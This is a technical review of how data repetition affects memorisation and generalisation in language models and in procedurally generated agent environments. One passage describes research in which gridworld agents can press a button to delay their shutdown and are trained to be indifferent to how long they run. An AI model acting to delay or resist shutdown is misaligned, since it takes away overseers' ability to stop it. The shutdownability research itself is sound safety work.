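All these comparisons test models on new problems of the kind they were trained on. Tan and colleagues also tested their models on other subjects. Training on mathematics improved results on other mathematics tests, hardly changed them on programming and science questions, and made some of the larger models worse at logic puzzles. More distinct mathematics problems would probably not have fixed that. For broader abilities, the range of tasks seems to matter more than how often each one is repeated.

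### Tasks made by a program

The obvious way to bring post-training closer to the infinite-data regime is to generate the tasks. *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller, 2025) does this for models that use software tools, such as a program that looks up a price. Its system, RandomWorld, starts from 73 hand-made types of data, including month names, film titles and hotel ratings. It picks input and output types at random and has a language model invent a tool that connects them. It then chains two to eight tools together so that one tool's output can be another's input, fills in random values, and has a language model write an instruction for the whole chain. The correct result is already known, so answers are easy to check.

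Sullivan and colleagues generated 12,000 tasks for about $150. In reinforcement learning, they used each task once, with eight attempts per task, while the fine-tuned versions went through their data four to six times. Both kinds of training improved results on outside tests of tool use, and the gains increased with the number of tools and tasks.

The reinforcement learning run never repeated a task, but its tasks reused the same 550 generated tools and six hand-made ones. If the average chain had five calls, the full set of tasks contained about 60,000 calls, or about 108 per tool. A hundred times as many tasks built from the same tools would add new combinations and new random values, but no new kind of tool. The same problem arises with Lampinen and colleagues' agents, which met the same causal patterns repeatedly in new episodes.

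The filters narrow the range further. A language model rated every proposed tool for realism, and the system discarded 89 percent of them. The system also discarded any task that a language model could not solve even with extra help, such as a list of only the tools it needed, in the right order. This removes broken instructions, but also sound tasks that are too hard for the checking model.

Other researchers use the internet as a source of varied tasks. Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Internet-Scale Training for Agents*, gave a language model the addresses of a million websites and asked it to propose a task for each one or reject the site as unsuitable, which left about 150,000 sites. People who tried a sample of the tasks could complete up to 89 percent of them, depending on which model had proposed them, compared with 54 percent of tasks written by human annotators.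 Agents trained only on human demonstrations did poorly on a wide range of real sites, and adding the generated data more than doubled their performance there.

There are hundreds of millions of websites, so this supply would last much longer than RandomWorld's 73 types. The harder problem is deciding whether the agent has succeeded, since nobody knows the right result in advance. Trabucco and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and it was right 82.6 percent of the time. Suppose that 167 of 1,000 attempts really succeed, close to the rate they report for one agent, and that the judge is equally accurate on successes and failures. It would accept 138 of the successes and 145 of the failures, so more than half of the accepted attempts would be failures. Generating more tasks would not reduce that share, but keeping only the verdicts that the judge is most confident about would, because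 its accuracy on those was up to 93.1 percent.

Even with perfect checking, someone has to decide what tasks the generator should make. Jiang expects this to become much like choosing pretraining data, with people designing tasks in their own fields and no single objective for judging which tasks are worth having. The choice matters because reasoning learned through reinforcement learning can collapse on tasks outside the training distribution. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) found this even with synthetic tasks that the researchers could control completely.

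## Memorisation and general rules when data are never repeated

A model that trains on each example only once can still memorise some of them, and what it learns need not be a general rule. A gap of zero between training and test loss does not rule out memorisation or show that the model has learned a rule, because the gap can be close to zero for a model that has memorised a few thousand documents, and for one that has learned nothing.

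### Definitions of memorisation

The strictest test is for verbatim memorisation, where the model reproduces training text exactly. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, count a training sequence as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly when it always picks the most probable token. The test is somewhat fragile, since Eichin and colleagues could not confirm 10 to 20 percent of the sequences that earlier researchers had listed as memorised, probably because small numerical differences between computers changed some tokens.

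A model that cannot reproduce a document verbatim may still have learned the facts in it. *FictionalQA* (2025) tests whether models can answer questions about facts seen only in training documents, and reports that they very often learn such facts without memorising the wording. A model that fails a verbatim test could therefore still reveal private facts from its training data.

Passing the test doesn't prove memorisation either, since a model can complete the alphabet without having stored any particular document. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, therefore compare models trained with a document and models trained without it:

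$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}[M(S, x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}[M(S, x)]$$

Here $S$ is a random subset of the training documents, and $M(S, x)$ is the share of tokens in document $x$ that a model trained on $S$ predicts correctly. The mango buyer from earlier looks up every mango in a table and answers "good" if it isn't there. A bad mango has a score of 1 because the buyer gets it right only if it is in the table. The table stores good mangoes too, but they have a score of 0 because the buyer would get them right anyway.

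Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Among news articles, a report written in capital letters scored 0.65, while an automatically generated notice about stock options scored 0.04. The notice had many near copies, so removing one of them made little difference. A text with many copies can therefore be easy to recite and still have almost no counterfactual memorisation. (These models went through their data 60 times, so the scores do not show what a single exposure does.)

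Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, use a looser definition, which they call functional memorisation. It asks whether a model still predicts a text better because it once trained on it. They take a saved model and compute

$$\Delta(\tau) = \ell_{\text{unseen}} - \ell_{\tau}$$

where $\ell_{\text{unseen}}$ is its average loss on new text and $\ell_{\tau}$ is its loss on text that it trained on $\tau$ tokens earlier. As long as the difference stays above some threshold, the text counts as memorised.

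### Recall and the number of copies

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that verbatim recall grows log-linearly with repetition. Each tenfold increase in the number of copies adds roughly the same amount to the share of text that a model can reproduce. Larger models and longer prompts also increased recall.

The growth depends on the training objective. *Apertus* (2025) used the "goldfish loss", which leaves some tokens out of the loss so that the model doesn't learn every step of a sequence. It found no verbatim recall of test passages that its models had trained on up to 128 times, even with prompts of up to 5,000 tokens.

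Eichin and colleagues looked into why most memorised text needs copies. When training subtracts a vector $u$ from the weights, the loss on a sequence $x$ changes by about

$$\Delta \ell(x) \approx -\,\nabla \ell(x) \cdot u$$

The loss on $x$ falls if $u$ points in roughly the same direction as the gradient of that loss, and rises if it points the opposite way. In the one-weight example, a step that improved one prediction made another worse. A language model forgets in the same way when updates from other text undo what it has learned.

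One study of Pythia, a family of public language models with many saved checkpoints, split the memorised sequences into those with more than five copies in the training data and those with five or fewer. For the frequent sequences, updates from other text worked against the memorised solution from early in training, so the model had to keep relearning them. For the rare ones, updates from other text were neutral on average, so little caused the model to forget them.

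This explains how some rare text can stay memorised for most of a training run. It doesn't show memorisation after one exposure, because the rare group includes sequences with five copies. Each group also had only 32 sequences, and Eichin and colleagues simulated each exposure by adding the sequences to a batch instead of finding the steps at which they really occurred.

### What one exposure leaves behind

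Zuo and colleagues trained a model with 100 million weights on 500 billion tokens of web text without repeats. The model's advantage on text it had already seen was largest for text from about 0.15 billion tokens earlier, and most of it disappeared between 1 and 5 billion tokens. They call this period the memorisation window. The curves were nearly identical for models saved after 20 billion and 500 billion tokens.

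A window of 5 billion tokens covers only the last 1 percent of that run. For texts in the other 99 percent, the trace left by training was close to zero on average. This matches the findings of Bergsma and colleagues, who re-measured losses and found that their models did about as well on early batches as on unseen text. However, Zuo and colleagues kept the step size constant, while most developers reduce it towards the end of training, which changes how much the model keeps from late batches.

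A model could memorise a few texts word for word even if the average is near zero. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a direct test with two Pythia models, of 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights. The researchers put a new sequence into a single batch, continued training for 200 steps and measured the longest stretch of it that the model could reproduce. This length peaked 25 to 100 steps after the exposure. It was much shorter with larger batches, as one would expect, because the sequence then contributes a smaller share of the gradient. The researchers conclude that with Pythia's normal batch of 1,024 sequences, a model with fewer than 6.9 billion weights is extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary sequence in one exposure.

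The same researchers manually examined the rare sequences that the larger model did reproduce and found four patterns that create an illusion of memorisation after one exposure. For example, some of the text follows a common template or differs only slightly from a passage with many copies. A software licence with an unusual company name may occur only once, but a model can complete it after training on thousands of other licences.

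An experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) supports this explanation. The researchers took 1,000 sequences that a language model with a billion weights could complete verbatim, removed every exact copy from the training data and trained the model again. The new model still completed a significant fraction of them without having seen the exact sequences, perhaps because near copies remained in the data or because the text was easy to predict.

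Even so, theory gives a reason to expect some memorisation of rare text. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, study a learner that has to recognise members of a group from $n$ examples, where each example consists of $d$ measurements and each measurement is only slightly informative. With one example, the learner can't tell which part of a measurement is typical of the group and which part is accidental, so it has to keep both. With more examples, the accidents average out. For one version of the problem, they prove that every accurate learner must retain irrelevant information about its examples of order

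$$\frac{d}{n} \text{ bits}$$

With 10,000 measurements, and ignoring constant factors, the limit is 10,000 bits for one example and 100 bits for a hundred. Simple algorithms come close to this limit. A model can avoid memorising a rare text only by being inaccurate on that kind of text, which may be what usually happens when it sees the text only once.

### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training small models on random tokens, where there is no general rule to learn. A sequence of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 contains

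$$64 \times \log_2 2048 = 704 \text{ bits}$$

If a trained model's loss on the sequence, also measured in bits, is lower than that, the model must have stored the difference. As the training set grew, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.9 million weights could store about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 such sequences.

The model needed a huge amount of repetition to fill this capacity. Training ran for a million steps with 2,048 sequences in each, so in a training set of 36,000 sequences, each would have come up about 57,000 times. With 8 million sequences, each would have come up about 256 times, and the model stored only about 55 percent of what it stored from smaller sets. The figure of 3.6 bits is therefore an estimate of what the weights can hold, and a model would store much less from a single pass over random data.

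At the same rate, a model with 8 billion weights could hold about 29 billion bits. Spread evenly over 15 trillion training tokens, that would be 0.002 bits per token, or about 2 bits for a document of 1,000 tokens, so the model can't store much about most documents. But the limit applies only to the total, so the model could still memorise some passages. If storing a 50-token passage takes 100 bits beyond a general knowledge of the language, 1 percent of the capacity is enough for 2.9 million passages.

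Morris and colleagues measured memorisation of real text by subtracting what a stronger reference model could predict, so that knowledge of the language did not count. They used web text with all duplicates removed. As the training set grew, the share of training sequences that a model could complete fell until it matched the share for unseen sequences. The model's remaining successes were therefore due to generalisation.

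They also tried to tell from the loss whether a sequence had been in the training set. With 1.5 billion weights and 19 million training sequences, the test scored 96, compared with 50 for guessing. With 171 million sequences, it scored 55. For models trained on at least 100 tokens per weight, they predict that the test would do no better than guessing on an average example. Real training data are less clean, though, and the people most worried about memorisation are usually concerned about an atypical document.

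### Spacing repeats by the memorisation window

Zuo and colleagues propose using the window to decide when to repeat a text in training. Developers usually shuffle the data when training for several epochs, so a text may return soon after its first reading or much later. They instead keep the same order in every epoch, so that in an epoch of $N$ tokens each text returns after exactly $N$ tokens. If $N$ is longer than the window, the text is almost new to the model again, whereas with a shorter $N$ the model still retains much of what it would learn from the repeat. In a run with $N$ at 4 billion tokens, the loss fell as fast per token as with fresh data, though the smaller variety of text still limited the model's final performance.

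They tested the idea with 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics and varied $N$ by adding different amounts of web text. Accuracy on a mathematics test peaked after about 30 epochs when each epoch had 0.85 billion tokens, about 125 with 0.95 billion, and about 175 with 1.6 billion. Doubling the epoch to 3.2 billion tokens made little difference.

Spacing probably explains only part of this. The peak came four times as late, but the epoch was only 12 percent longer (0.95 billion tokens instead of 0.85 billion), and both epochs were shorter than the estimated window of 1 to 5 billion. The share of web text also rose, from 6 to 16 percent. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not separate the effect of spacing from that of web text, and they found that even 6 percent of web text was far better than none.

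Other results support spacing out repeats. Chai and Xiong got a much higher loss when they trained a model on each block of text several times in a row, with no spacing. When a model is trained for two epochs on a corpus of 3 trillion tokens, each text recurs after 600 windows of 5 billion tokens. This long gap may be partly why a few epochs over a huge corpus do so little harm, although Zuo and colleagues suspect that larger models forget more slowly.

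### Grokking

A model trained repeatedly on the same data can memorise it first and learn the general rule much later. Suppose a network must add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. There are 9,409 possible pairs, and the network trains on half of them over and over. Its accuracy on this half soon reaches 100 percent but stays close to chance on the other half. After many more epochs, accuracy on the other half may also climb to nearly 100 percent, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

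*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that grokking is unlike typical large-scale training, where test curves closely follow training curves. It also notes that the jump seen in grokking looks less remarkable when plotted as loss than as accuracy.

The delay has no direct counterpart in a single pass, because there is no fixed set for the model to fit first. A model can still make no progress for a long time and then improve suddenly, but its training and test accuracy will improve together.

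Ordinary pretraining does not seem to have a separate memorisation stage either. In the billion-parameter Pythia model, Eichin and colleagues found that much of the memorisation had developed by step 10,000. Accuracy on BLiMP, which tests whether a model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, reached its first plateau at about the same time.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for something similar in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights that trained for close to one epoch. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed low. By this definition, a model can "memorise" a text before training on it, if the text is easy enough to predict. They grouped texts by when they were memorised and matched them with similar benchmark questions. Well after the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, the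 model's performance on the matching questions rose, and the delay varied between groups. They call this local grokking.

This evidence has several problems. Li and colleagues grouped the benchmark questions by when the model began to get them consistently right, so a sharp rise within each group partly results from the grouping. They also fine-tuned every checkpoint before testing it. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) objects that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the effect, and that Li and colleagues had no validation set to compare with the training texts.

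Muckatira and colleagues trained small models on about 200 million tokens and tested them on sentence pairs from BLiMP, in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. For each pair, they identified the phrase that determines which sentence is grammatical and checked whether it appeared word for word in the training text. The models reached 80 percent accuracy earlier on pairs whose phrase had appeared. This held for five of the six grammatical patterns that met the selection criteria, and randomly splitting the pairs into groups of the same sizes rarely produced a similar lag.

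Phrases that occur in the training text are probably made up of more common words, which the model would learn sooner anyway, and random splits do not rule this out. A pair also counted as exposed if its phrase appeared at any time in the 2,000 training steps, even after the model had begun to get the pair right. The experiment shows that models master familiar phrases before unfamiliar ones, but not that they memorise first and generalise later.

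### Arithmetic that models learn better with repeats

Fresh data should favour general rules, because a table of old examples can't reduce the loss on new ones if no example ever returns. Morris and colleagues found a related effect in models trained on fixed sets of text, which began to generalise once the data exceeded their capacity. But the argument is only about which solutions have a low population loss, and gradient steps may not find them.

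In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on arithmetic. In one task, the model had to multiply two whole numbers of up to a million and give the remainder after dividing the product by 67. Every run used 600 million training examples, counting repeats, but the number of distinct examples varied between runs.

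| Different examples (millions) | Average uses of each | Average accuracy (%) | Runs reaching 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 1.6 | 0 of 5 |
| 10 | 60 | 4.4 | 0 of 5 |
| 25 | 24 | 40.4 | 6 of 25 |
| 50 | 12 | 59.5 | 7 of 25 |
| 100 | 6 | 5.4 | 0 of 30 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 3.0 | 0 of 30 |

With unlimited data, the models always answered 0, which is right about 3 percent of the time. Charton and Kempe continued some runs to 2 billion examples, but no model with unlimited data learned the task. Models with 10 million examples or fewer also failed, because the data was repeated too often and they overfitted.

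The results for greatest common divisors were less extreme. After a billion examples, models that had reused 25 million pairs of numbers about 42 times each could recognise 62 of the divisors from 1 to 100, while models with unlimited data recognised 27.

This differs from grokking in that the models needed millions of examples instead of hundreds or thousands, the effect did not depend much on the choice of optimiser, and there was no long delay between fitting the training set and generalising.

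Charton and Kempe then combined fresh and repeated data. A quarter of the training examples came from a fixed set of 50,000 pairs, so the model used each of these about 3,000 times, and the rest were new. The number of divisors rose from 25 to 67. Choosing the repeated pairs at random worked about as well as choosing them carefully. But models failed to learn when the repeated and new examples were in separate batches.

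### Two copying tasks

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* gives an even clearer case, in which fresh data made a general rule harder to find. A small network had to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, with four examples showing which. Besides the initially imbalanced curriculum described above, the researchers used a balanced one, in which each task always made up half of the sequences.

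| Training sequences | Balanced: runs that found the rule | Imbalanced: runs that found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same 20,000 in every epoch | 22 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| New 20,000 in every epoch | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

If new data had no effect on the balanced runs, each would still have a 22 percent chance of success, and the chance of twenty failures would be $0.78^{20}$, or about 0.7 percent. So the difference is probably real. All runs lasted 120 epochs, and some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more training.

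The balanced task is difficult, probably because small steps beyond an easy partial solution reduce the loss very little. A network that guesses among the 50 symbols has a loss of $\ln 50$, or about 3.9. If it learns that the answer is always the first or the last symbol, the loss falls to $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and accuracy rises to 50 percent. The networks reached this point quickly. To do better, a network has to work out from the examples which task applies and use that to choose the symbol, and neither ability is much use without the other.

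Under the imbalanced curriculum, the networks learned the two tasks one after the other and partly in separate components. When the researchers disabled the attention block in the second layer, accuracy at copying the first symbol fell to 2 percent, while accuracy at copying the last symbol stayed at 99 percent. In the networks that succeeded under the balanced curriculum, both tasks depended on this block.

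The researchers suggest that, with a fixed training set, partly memorised answers may help the network discover how to use the examples. New sequences in every epoch would remove that help. This explanation is plausible but untested.

The 19 successes do not strictly belong to the infinite-data regime, because the mixture of tasks changed during training. A changing mixture may not be necessary, since all five runs in each direction also found the rule with constant mixtures of 15 to 85 percent, though more slowly. These runs appear to have reused a fixed set of sequences, so repeating them with fresh sequences would be useful.

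### Why repetition can speed up learning

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, trace part of the benefit to accidents of sampling. One of their tasks is parity, in which each input is a list of 1s and −1s and the label is the product of a few of them. The network has to find out which ones matter. For their theory they use the product of two inputs and a very simple network:

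$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,(w \cdot x)^2 - 1$$

Training has to adjust the first-layer weights $w$ to pick out the right inputs, but their gradient is proportional to the second-layer weight $a$, which starts close to zero. So $w$ barely changes until $a$ grows.

When training uses all possible inputs, the gradient that makes $a$ grow is of order $1/d$, where $d$ is the length of the list. When training uses a random set of $N$ examples, chance correlations between inputs and labels make this gradient of order $1/\sqrt{N}$. For a list of 100 inputs and a set of 400 examples, the gradient is 0.05 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants, so $a$ grows about five times as fast. Repeating the same set keeps pushing $a$ in the same direction. With new examples at every step, the chance correlations would change each time and their effects would mostly cancel.

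If this is right, the small set doesn't have to contain any information about the task. Liu and colleagues tested this by training networks on a small set with random labels before switching to the real task. These networks still learned faster than networks trained on the real task from the start. For parity, better starting weights or separate step sizes for the two layers removed the advantage of small sets. Similar changes reduced the advantage in transformers.

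Fresh data therefore fails in these tasks partly because of the usual training settings, and well-chosen settings might remove the need to repeat data. This explanation is probably incomplete, since it does not obviously account for why Charton and Kempe's models needed repeated and new examples in the same batch.

*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) studies another possible mechanism. In its simplest task, a network must find the one relevant token in a long sequence before it can calculate the answer. Progress is slow until the network learns to find that token, and repetition can shorten this stage. In one form of repetition, a special token appears at the relevant position in many different sequences. No sequence has to be repeated, so this uneven distribution of tokens can help even in the infinite-data regime.

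An uneven distribution also helps with greatest common divisors. Charton and Kempe cite an earlier result in which a model got 91 divisors right without a separate repeated set. Its training data had more small numbers and large divisors than a uniform sample. By repeating random pairs, they got only 67. Their unlimited data may have worked poorly more because nearly all the examples were hard than because they were new.

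Natural text is already very uneven, with common words, stock phrases and many easy sentences. It also contains a lot of repetition, and Charton and Kempe believe that the effect they found already occurs in pretraining. Liu and colleagues do not expect the advantage of small sets to be directly visible in most web text, because it contains these duplicates and free-form text has less clear structure. They think the advantage is more likely to appear in formal reasoning, and cite the fine-tuning experiments of Kopiczko and colleagues, though much of the gain in those experiments came from learning to finish answers.

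For language as a whole, the evidence still favours fresh data. In Chai and Xiong's pretraining runs, a repeated token was worth at most about as much as a new one, so a large benefit from repetition is unlikely. But a model could fail to learn a skill as narrow as multiplication modulo 67 without any visible effect on its average loss.

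## Agents that never repeat an episode as a model of language model training

Few developers could afford to pretrain a large language model a hundred times to find out how small changes in training affect what it learns. Maze agents are cheap enough to train that many times, and Brown and Young trained 298 of them. But results from maze agents are evidence about language models only if the two kinds of training are alike in the ways that matter. Researchers can make them alike in one way by never giving an agent the same episode twice.

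Lampinen and colleagues come closest to stating this as their reason. They wanted to know whether a language model, which learns passively from text, could learn to carry out experiments and use the results. They therefore built agents that, like language models, use a transformer as their memory, learn by imitating recorded behaviour and never train on the same episode twice.

Lampinen and colleagues do not spell out a general argument from such agents to language models. The following version is a reconstruction:

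1. A language model trains on most of its text about once.
2. An agent that trains on a few levels can score well by memorising them.
3. An agent that gets a new level in every episode can't score well that way.
4. What such an agent does, right or wrong, therefore reflects the distribution of levels, the reward and the biases of the learner.
5. Findings about such agents are therefore better evidence about language models than findings about agents that repeat their levels.

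The first premise, that training data never repeats, is a good approximation for the average loss in pretraining but a poor one for post-training, where prompts repeat. The claims about memorising are easier to test, because an experimenter can choose how many levels an agent trains on.

### How many levels close the gap

The standard experiments date from 2018 and 2019. Cobbe and colleagues built a game for them called CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left end of a level and gets a single reward for reaching a coin at the right end. They trained agents for 256 million moves on sets containing different numbers of levels, and did the same with random mazes. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agents solved.

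| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | Mazes, training levels | Mazes, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

Agents trained on 100 CoinRun levels solved nearly all of them but only two thirds of new ones. The gap almost disappeared with 16,000 training levels in CoinRun and 128,000 in the mazes. The mazes probably needed more levels because the agent saw only the nine-by-nine patch around it and had to remember where it had been.

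The gap closed even though levels still repeated many times. The agent with unlimited CoinRun levels played about 2 million levels. If the agent trained on 16,000 levels played a similar number of episodes, it saw each level about 125 times. So a new level in every episode is sufficient but not necessary to prevent this kind of memorising.

The score on new mazes rose from 68 percent with 1,000 training mazes to 99 percent with unlimited ones. This is better evidence than the training and test scores in the last row, which were bound to match because a training score on fresh levels is already a test score. (The unlimited levels came from $2^{32}$ random seeds, so very few repeated.)

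Training on more levels can help even after the gap between scores on training levels and new levels has closed. In a harder version of CoinRun, the agent had to find several coins scattered over a larger level. Agents trained on 25,600 levels scored 12.2 points on both those levels and new ones, while agents trained on unlimited levels scored about 16.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the comparison to Procgen, a set of 16 games. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on unseen ones.

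One of their experiments shows memorising more directly. The agents played the levels of a game in a fixed order, always starting from the first and moving on only after completing a level. They rarely got past the twentieth. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, so their training scores looked like real progress. Putting the levels in random order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

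Having few levels doesn't always make memorising easy. In eight of the games, agents trained only on a single hard level still had an average score of zero after 200 million moves, because they almost never found a reward to learn from. A large set of levels includes some easy ones, and what an agent learns on those can help with the harder ones.

Overfitting to levels is still a concern in recent work. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to have no preference about how long they run before shutdown. The agents collected coins in small gridworlds, where they could press a button to delay shutdown. Each agent played 32 rounds in equivalent gridworlds, and in round $i$ the reward for a coin had an extra factor of

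$$\lambda^{\,a - (i-1)/k}$$

where $\lambda$ is 0.9, $a$ is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same running time, and $k$ is the number of running times available. Suppose there are two running times and the agent chose the longer one in the first 31 rounds. In the last round the factor is about 0.2 for the longer time and 5.1 for the shorter one. The agent can't see its earlier choices, so the best it can do is to choose between the two at random.

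This method requires some repetition, and Cullen and colleagues worry about overfitting. Their 976 training gridworlds included rotated and mirrored copies of each design, so there were at most 122 different designs. In 200 new gridworlds, the agents collected a larger share of the coins available in their chosen running time than agents with an ordinary reward did. The share was 11 percent larger with one training algorithm and 18 percent larger with another. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the randomness of the agents' choices reduced overfitting.

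Unlimited levels would be a good way to test this explanation. If every set of 32 rounds used a newly generated gridworld, less overfitting to particular layouts could not explain any remaining advantage.

### Several passes over each batch

With memorising ruled out, the argument attributes an agent's behaviour to the levels, the reward and the learner's biases. Some results fit this well. With unlimited CoinRun levels, agents with a small image network solved 90 percent of new levels and agents with a deeper network solved 98 percent, in both cases without relying on memorised levels. Brown and Young's agents usually followed an object's shape more than its colour, a bias other researchers had already found in the same type of network.

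But the argument omits the training algorithm, which can make an agent fail despite an endless supply of new tasks. PPO, the algorithm in most of these experiments, learns from each batch of moves several times. On each pass it splits the batch into smaller pieces and takes a gradient step on each piece. In CoinRun, a batch contained 65,536 moves, and three passes with eight pieces each made 24 gradient steps. For each move, PPO tries to increase

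$$\min\left(r\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\hat{A}$ estimates how much better the move turned out than expected, and $r$ is the probability of move $a$ in situation $s$ under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that recorded the batch. If a good move had a probability of 0.20 and $\epsilon$ is 0.2, raising that probability increases the objective only up to 0.24. This limits how much the policy can adapt to chance features of one batch, although a large gradient step can overshoot the limit.

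In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) found that the limit can be too loose. They treat all the updates on one batch as a single large step of gradient descent. If that step is too big for the noise in the batch, the policy keeps jumping around a good solution without settling on it.

They tested this on simulated robots with 512 randomly generated bodies. Some agents had stopped improving at a poor level, but they immediately started learning again when the researchers constrained the policy to stay closer to its earlier versions. When the researchers loosened this constraint on better agents, their performance dropped to the same poor level.

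The next experiment used agents trained on Kinetix, which generates physics tasks at random. With about 2,000 copies of the environment running in parallel, performance stopped improving before 10 billion moves and later began to fall. With more than a million copies, it kept improving up to a trillion moves. If the copies are independent, using 512 times as many reduces a batch's sampling error by a factor of about 23 ($\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$).

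Both runs had an unlimited supply of tasks, so a shortage of new ones can't explain the early plateau. A researcher who had done only the smaller run might have blamed the tasks or the network for a failure that came from too little data per update.

Reusing batches weakens the comparison with language models, because pretraining normally takes one gradient step per batch and so has no exact counterpart to this cause of failure. The reuse seems fairly harmless in simple games, since the CoinRun agents made three passes over every batch and still solved 98 percent of new levels. On the robot task, more passes made an early plateau more likely when the policy was free to move far from its earlier versions. A researcher who wants a closer match with pretraining can make a single pass over each batch, but the agent will then need to play more episodes.

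Never reusing a batch prevents memorisation, but it doesn't ensure that a network will find the general rule. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* justifies its use of new sequences by arguing that a network with no fixed pool to overfit has to learn the structure of the task. The researchers were therefore surprised by the failures under the balanced curriculum.

### Data that depend on the agent

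A maze agent's moves affect the data it learns from, unlike a language model's outputs in pretraining. This can make a mistake permanent even when every level is new.

Suppose that every level begins with a fork. The left corridor always gives a reward of 0.6. In 80 percent of levels the right corridor gives a reward of 1, and in the rest it gives 0, so its average is 0.8. An agent tries each corridor twice and from then on takes the one with the better average. It chooses the right corridor only if it gets the reward there both times, which happens with probability $0.8^2 = 0.64$. In the other 36 percent of runs, the agent goes left in every later episode and gets 0.2 less reward per episode, on average, than it would by going right. New levels would not correct the mistake, because the agent no longer collects data about the right corridor.

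Real algorithms keep some randomness in the agent's choices, which makes such mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out. A learner that imitates recordings avoids this mistake as long as the recorded players used both corridors.

Jiang reports that he and his coauthors doubled an existing algorithm's generalisation performance on Procgen by giving it a better exploration strategy, without any explicit regularisation.

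In some training programs, the agent also influences which levels it trains on. Beukman and colleagues' program for Kinetix favoured levels that the current agent solved about half the time.

It helps to compare the stages of language model training with the agents on both counts:

| Training | Who produces the behaviour or text | Do tasks or texts repeat? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of a language model | Mostly people | Rarely, for most text |
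| Reinforcement learning of a language model | The model | Often |
| Lampinen and colleagues' agents | A programmed expert | No |
| Brown and Young's agents | The agent | No |
| Procgen agents with 500 levels | The agent | Often |

The imitating agents are the closest match for pretraining. Brown and Young's agents resemble pretraining in their supply of new material and post-training in producing their own data, but they match neither stage in both respects. The closest match for reinforcement learning of language models is the agent with a fixed set of levels. Jiang thinks the problem has essentially the same structure as Procgen, because a language model practises on a finite set of prompts and then has to deal with new ones.

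This is a serious objection to using agents with unlimited levels as a model of post-training, but it may matter less than it seems. The CoinRun agents generalised almost perfectly from 16,000 levels, though they played each one about 125 times. Tan and colleagues found no significant harm from repeating mathematics problems up to 25 times. When repetition has so little effect, agents trained with and without repeats should behave similarly. A developer can also generate tasks and use each one only once, as Sullivan and colleagues did for tool use, which makes the agent with unlimited levels the better comparison.

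### Endless levels from a narrow program

A maze generator can produce more levels than any agent could play, but it produces only mazes, while pretraining text covers almost everything people write about.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) separates the number of tasks from their variety. Its main set of tasks used 4,000 worlds with different layouts. A comparison set replaced those worlds with 5,000 starting arrangements of objects in a single empty room, which kept the number of tasks similar but made them much less varied. Results in the varied worlds kept improving with model size up to at least 75 million weights, while larger models soon stopped helping in the empty room.

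If a small model can already learn nearly everything there is to learn from a generator's episodes, more episodes won't make the agent's situation more like a language model's. This matters for claims about generalisation. Suppose a maze agent goes to the wrong object because the goal in every training maze was both red and a cross. A language model has trained on many sentences about red things that aren't crosses and crosses that aren't red. It may still make a similar mistake, but the share of maze agents that do so is very weak evidence of how often a language model would.

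One reply is that the experiment is informative because it is narrow. Brown and Young wrote the program, so they know that colour and shape were perfectly correlated throughout an agent's training, whereas nobody could check for such a correlation across 15 trillion tokens of text.

Another reply is that broad pretraining data can contain very little relevant to a particular behaviour. Post-training is often similarly narrow. For example, Sullivan and colleagues' 12,000 tasks all came from the same few hundred tools. During post-training, a model can learn habits that pretraining neither reinforces nor corrects.

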